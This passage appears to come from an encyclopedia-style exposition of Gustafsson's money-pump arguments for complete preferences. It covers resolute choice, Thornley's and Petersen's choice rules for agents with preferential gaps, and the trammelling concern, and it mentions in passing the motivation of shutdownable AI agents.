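Gustafsson instead assumes only that the agent stays rational at offers she can reach without choosing irrationally, and that she trusts herself to do so. He then rules out one possibility at a time.

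Suppose first that she could reach offer 4 without an irrational choice. She would still trust herself there, and she would know that she might pick the orange less a dollar. Refusing the orange at offer 3 would then violate Precaution. But she can only reach offer 4 by refusing the orange, which contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the first three refusals must be irrational.

Now suppose that she could refuse both of the first two offers without choosing irrationally. Refusing the third must then be irrational, so she would take the orange. At the first offer, she could foresee that refusing would lead her either to pay $2 or to get the orange. Refusing it would therefore violate Precaution, which contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the first two refusals must be irrational.

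Finally, suppose that refusing the first offer is not irrational. Then refusing the second must be irrational, so she would pay $2 there. But she prefers paying $1 to paying $2, so refusing the first offer would be irrational, which is again a contradiction. She is therefore required to pay the dollar at once. This proof removes the worry about self-trust, but it uses precaution at two of its three steps, so it does not help against someone who rejects that rule.

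### From one strange situation to all situations

Few people will ever meet an exploiter with these four offers. Gustafsson relies on the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to conclude that their preferential gaps are irrational anyway. According to this principle, preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Because the principle covers only preferences that force a violation, Gustafsson needs a forcing pump and cannot rely on Hammond's.

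The principle rests on the idea that there is no "rational luck", by analogy with moral luck. Whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in, so it does not matter how unlikely the pump is. Gustafsson is not trying to show that complete preferences are useful, or that people with incomplete preferences tend to lose money.

This is plausible for some flaws, such as contradictory beliefs, which are a defect even if nobody ever asks the question that would reveal them. It is less clear that a gap is such a defect. Rabinowicz had already argued that people can be exploitable without being irrational if their attitudes are well-grounded, and someone with good reasons for a gap could say that the pump exploits her even though she is reasonable. Preferential Invulnerability rules this out, so she would have to reject it or one of the premises used to derive the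 loss.

The pump must also be possible, which is not obvious for every pair of options. Gustafsson discusses an example of John Broome's in which someone chooses between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. She distinguishes staying home when the only alternative is Rome from staying home when the only alternative is the mountains. Nobody can offer her a choice between the first and mountaineering, because mountaineering would then be an alternative. Gustafsson replies that she can rationally care that turning down the mountains would make her a coward, but not about the alternative itself. He therefore redescribes the option as staying home without being a coward, which he thinks an exploiter could offer as an alternative to mountaineering. He responds in the same way to the objection that completeness requires preferences between options nobody could choose between.

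Another possible objection is that completeness requires an opinion about every possible pair of options, which no human mind could store. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for working out each one when needed. This makes completeness feasible in principle, though someone who has thought hard about two careers and still cannot rank them may lack such a method.

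### What depends on completeness

Much of Gustafsson's case for expected utility theory relies on his argument for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum, but cannot rank the apple against the plum. She violates transitivity, and he rules out her preferences by appealing to completeness. In 2016 he had argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but can be indeterminate. In his example, someone compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. If her preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete, she has some complete ranking of the careers, but there is no fact about which ranking it is.

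Gustafsson also uses the Precaution Money Pump against apparent counterexamples to transitivity that involve no preferential gaps. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1, yet prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. Her indifference, like a preferential gap, persists when one option is made slightly worse, so Gustafsson argues that a version of the pump would work on her too.

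His argument for independence depends on both completeness and transitivity. The version he needs for expected utility theory is a one-way conditional. If an agent prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a lottery that might give her X to the same lottery with Y in place of X. He uses weaker assumptions to defend a weaker version, which only forbids her to have the opposite preference between the lotteries. His argument for continuity, which he describes as almost a money-pump argument, relies on all three of the other axioms.

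Strong Acyclicity says that if an agent likes each option in a series at least as much as the next, she must not prefer the last to the first. It does not require complete preferences. Even if gaps in preferences are rational, an agent who prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum must not prefer the plum to the apple. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura claimed in 2005 that Strong Acyclicity is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Gustafsson disagrees, because the agent who pays a dollar for her own apple in the Precaution Money Pump satisfies Strong Acyclicity.

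## Whether keeping to a plan or remembering past options blocks the argument

An agent can get through the Precaution Money Pump without losing anything if she decides at the start to keep her apple. Under the first two offers, she would pay to keep the apple, and she would rather keep it for free. The third offer is an orange and the fourth is an orange less a dollar (B−), and she prefers neither to the apple. She therefore never prefers to depart from her plan. Under the Conservative Approach, an agent follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, so she would refuse all four offers and leave with the apple and all her money. She could also plan to refuse the first two offers and then take the orange.

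The Conservative Approach does not protect someone with cyclic preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate could plan to refuse every offer and keep her full professorship. But the last offer is an assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full professorship, so the approach no longer requires her to follow the plan. To avoid the loss, she would have to act against a preference, which an agent with a preferential gap would not have to do.

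### Other ways of being resolute

The other five of Gustafsson's six versions of resolute choice are meant to protect agents with cyclic preferences too. On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows her plan even though she prefers not to. On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes her preferences, and on the Constraint Approach, adopting it makes her unable to deviate. The Second-Order Approach gives her a higher-level preference for steadfastness. On the Fine-Grained Approach, she cares about whether she reached an outcome by sticking to her plan, so keeping an apple as planned is a different outcome from keeping it on a whim.

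Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference that already reflects everything one cares about. If an agent has to change her preferences to escape exploitation, he concludes that the original preferences were at fault. He also argues that a plan that changes her preferences or removes her later options is an extra option at the start, and an exploiter could attach a high enough cost to it to deter her. A preference for steadfastness belongs among her overall preferences, which turns the Second-Order Approach into the Fine-Grained one. But he thinks it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake, because her reasons for adopting it may no longer apply.

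Someone might defend the Revision Approach for gaps in particular, since people often form a view about two options only when they have to choose. Gustafsson replies that an agent who has not yet compared two options need not have a gap between them. She has a gap only if she still would not rank them after comparing them.

### Whether the forgone orange still matters

Gustafsson replies to the Conservative Approach that the agent may also abandon her plan. Suppose she has refused the first three offers and now has to choose between the apple and B−. At the start, her only reason to reject a plan that ended with B− was presumably that she could get the orange for free. The free orange is no longer available, so it is a sunk cost, and she has no preference between the two options that remain. If she takes B−, her earlier refusal of the orange will seem irrational, but Gustafsson denies that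 this makes her irrational now.

His argument needs only the claim that taking B− would not be irrational. In that case, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution requires her to take the orange at the third offer, whatever she plans to do later, and the rest of the pump follows.

The Conservative Approach therefore blocks the argument only if rationality requires the agent to follow it. In that case, taking B− would be irrational and she could safely refuse the orange. But such a requirement conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, just as a requirement to follow one's tie-breaking rule would.

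A defender of gaps could answer that keeping the apple does not make the agent worse off by her own standards. People who honour sunk costs usually do make themselves worse off, like someone who sits through a film she dislikes because she paid for the ticket. But the agent does not prefer either B− or the apple to the other, so she can follow her plan without going against her preferences.

This shows that she may keep the apple at the last offer, which Gustafsson accepts, but not that she would be irrational to take B−. It does make separability less obvious in this case. An agent who prefers one of her remaining options can choose on that basis, with no need to consider the past. But when she has a gap, her preferences do not determine what she should do, and it is harder to see why nothing else could.

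Separability also makes the earlier choice irrational whatever the agent does next, as in Gustafsson's derivation of precaution. So an agent who refuses the orange, keeps her apple as planned and loses nothing has still been irrational. This seems at least as hard to accept as the idea that a past option can matter when an agent's preferences do not settle her choice.

### Never choosing worse than what one turned down

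In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that depends on past options rather than past plans. An agent who follows it never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, if she trades her apple for an orange, she will then refuse to trade the orange for the apple less a dollar (A−), because she likes A− less than the apple she turned down.

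The policy has the following effects in the Precaution Money Pump, if the agent refuses each offer in turn:

| Offer | Already turned down | What the policy forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apple, less $1 (A−) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Apple, less $2 (A−−) | A− | Taking A−− |
| 3. Orange (B) | A−, A−− | Nothing |
| 4. Orange, less $1 (B−) | A−, A−−, B | Taking B− |

The policy does not forbid her to pay a dollar at the first offer, because she has not yet turned anything down. To avoid paying, she also has to foresee that she will follow the policy later. She can then work out that refusing will leave her with the apple or the orange for free. She prefers the free apple to A− and cannot rank the orange against A−. Precautionary backward induction, which Gustafsson uses to argue that she must pay, therefore forbids her to pay.

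Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump against gaps and never makes her act against a preference. He assumes that she knows what offers she will get, that she uses backward induction and that her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the policy forbade an option because she had turned down something better, and left her with only an option she liked even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than what she had turned down. She would have foreseen this and not turned down the better option.

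The proof needs transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum, but cannot rank the apple against the plum. If she turns down the apple and then has to choose between the pear and the plum, the policy forbids the pear, so she has to take the plum even though she prefers the pear. Gustafsson rules out such preferences by appealing to completeness, which doesn't help someone who rejects completeness.

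In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson replied that a policy of this kind is the Conservative Approach. The two differ slightly, because an agent who plans to keep the apple must refuse the free orange under the Conservative Approach but may take it under Thornley's policy. Gustafsson's objection still applies to both, since both let options the agent no longer has affect what she may choose.

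*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about cyclic preferences, questions why an agent should ignore her past when she can remember it. Gustafsson answers that his argument does not depend on the agent forgetting her past. An agent who has traded away her apple may remember it, but that gives her no reason to rule out A−, which is no worse than anything she can still get.

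He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks exploitability alone supports the policy. But an agent with good reasons for a gap in her preferences would have to fill it with a ranking she has no grounds for, while the policy lets her keep the preferences she has.

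### Petersen's choice rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives a more general rule and proves theorems about it. He and Thornley were interested in AI agents that would let people shut them down, and Thornley's design for such agents relies on preferential gaps. If these gaps led agents to accept avoidable losses, it would be harder to make capable agents that would let people shut them down.

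Petersen starts from a rule for single choices called strong maximality, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent eliminates every option she likes less than another available option. She then eliminates any remaining option that she considers exactly as good as one she has eliminated. Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if and only if:

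- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and
- (b) no other plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule permits only plans that end with the free apple or the free orange. It rules out paying at the first offer, because the agent prefers the free apple to A−. If she reaches the fourth offer, B− meets condition (a), because she cannot rank it against the apple, but fails condition (b), because she could have had the orange for free.

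The rule also handles the case of the apple, the pear and the plum. At the start, the agent eliminates the pear because she prefers the apple, and the plum because she prefers the pear. She takes the apple and never faces the choice that causes trouble for Thornley's policy. Petersen can therefore assume only Strong Acyclicity instead of transitivity, a weaker condition that bans circular preferences but allows gaps.

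His first theorem about the rule covers agents who know what choices they face and meet no chance events. For such an agent, a plan is permissible at the start if and only if the rest of it remains permissible as she carries it out. She can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. She therefore never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds even if she is "naive", meaning that at each point she sets out on a permissible plan without asking whether she will stick to it.

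With chance events, Petersen proves the same consistency for naive agents as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. For agents who combine backward induction with his rule, the proof does not need this restriction. Both results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same. He needs condition (b) because backward induction with strong maximality alone is not enough.

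Another of Petersen's results seems to contradict Gustafsson because the two use "forcing" differently. The result is that agents who satisfy Strong Acyclicity and use strong maximality are immune to forcing money pumps when there is no uncertainty, even if they are myopic. Gustafsson's agent satisfies Strong Acyclicity and still has to pay in the Precaution Money Pump. But for Petersen, a pump is forcing only if the agent's own preferences compel her to accept a loss. Gustafsson's agent could refuse every offer without acting against any of her preferences, so she has to pay only if rationality also requires precaution.

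Gustafsson can therefore accept Petersen's theorems, which show that an agent who follows the rule avoids losses, but not that she would be irrational to break it. Condition (b) depends on plans that may no longer be available, so Decision-Tree Separability rules it out as a requirement of rationality. The theorems do show that a defender of gaps who rejects separability has a consistent alternative that works in far more cases than a single four-offer pump.

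### Behaving as if one's preferences were complete

An agent who keeps to a plan can look as if she has a preference she lacks. If she plans to keep the apple, she will refuse both the orange and B−, just as she would if she preferred apples. One might object that she avoids exploitation only by acting as if her preferences were complete, and that the money-pump argument therefore succeeds.

Petersen calls this the "trammelling concern". In reply, he distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit from what they require and from what she actually chooses. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but going to the hay would have been just as permissible. Similarly, the agent's plan to keep the apple does not mean she prefers it.

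The objection is harder to answer when an agent makes several choices and keeps everything she picks. Suppose she can first take either an apple or an orange with a dollar, and then either an apple with a dollar or an orange. If she picked the fruit without the dollar both times, no complete ranking of the fruits could explain her choices. She would have given up a dollar to get an apple instead of an orange, and then another to get an orange instead of an apple. But she would end up with one of each fruit when she could have had one of each and two dollars, so Petersen's rule forbids these choices.

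The rule excludes the one pattern of choices that would have revealed the gap in her preferences, so every combination it permits fits some complete ranking. Taking two apples fits valuing an apple over an orange by more than a dollar, taking two oranges fits the reverse, and taking the dollar both times fits liking the fruits equally.

Petersen can still say that her preferences permitted all three plans and did not settle which one she would follow. This answers the objection about rationality, since she has not had to give up her incomplete preferences. It helps less if someone needs those preferences to show in her behaviour.

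Unexpected offers create a further problem. Suppose the agent thinks she only has to choose between an apple and an orange, and takes the orange. Someone then offers her A− in exchange. An extended version of Petersen's rule requires her to keep the orange, because she could have had the free apple. She will always choose the orange over A− here, even though she cannot rank them. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but proves that it cannot happen if the new offers lead only to outcomes that were already available.

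For offers with new outcomes, he sets a limit on how far trammelling can go. He divides the options into groups so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. He then shows that her choice always stays open between at least as many options as there are groups. This result assumes no chance events and transitive preferences.

It also assumes that if she can rank one option against a second, and the second against a third, she can rank the first against the third. Ordinary preferential gaps violate this assumption. An agent can rank an apple against an apple with $1,000, and she would presumably prefer the apple with $1,000 to an orange, but she cannot rank the plain apple against the orange. Petersen's limit therefore applies to her only if no amount of money added to either option would let her rank the two.

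### Replies that leave separability alone

Thornley's and Petersen's proposals both reject Decision-Tree Separability as a general requirement. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, instead questions a common reason for believing that rational preferences can have gaps. Philosophers often infer that someone has a gap rather than being indifferent if she prefers neither the apple nor the orange, and adding a dollar to the apple does not make her prefer it.

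Raleigh points out that this inference assumes transitivity. If we assume completeness instead, the agent is indifferent between the orange and each version of the apple, even though she prefers the apple with the dollar to the apple without it. Her preferences are then complete but intransitive. We can't tell from the example which requirement she violates unless we already have a reason to favour one over the other.

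Raleigh's point weakens the case for gaps but does not support Gustafsson's argument that they are irrational. Calling the agent's attitude indifference does not protect her from the Precaution Money Pump either, because Gustafsson applies a version of it to this kind of indifference too.

Incomplete preferences may also face objections that do not depend on money pumps. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that plausible principles about risk can require someone to prefer a coin flip between two trades over keeping what she has, even though she does not prefer either trade on its own.
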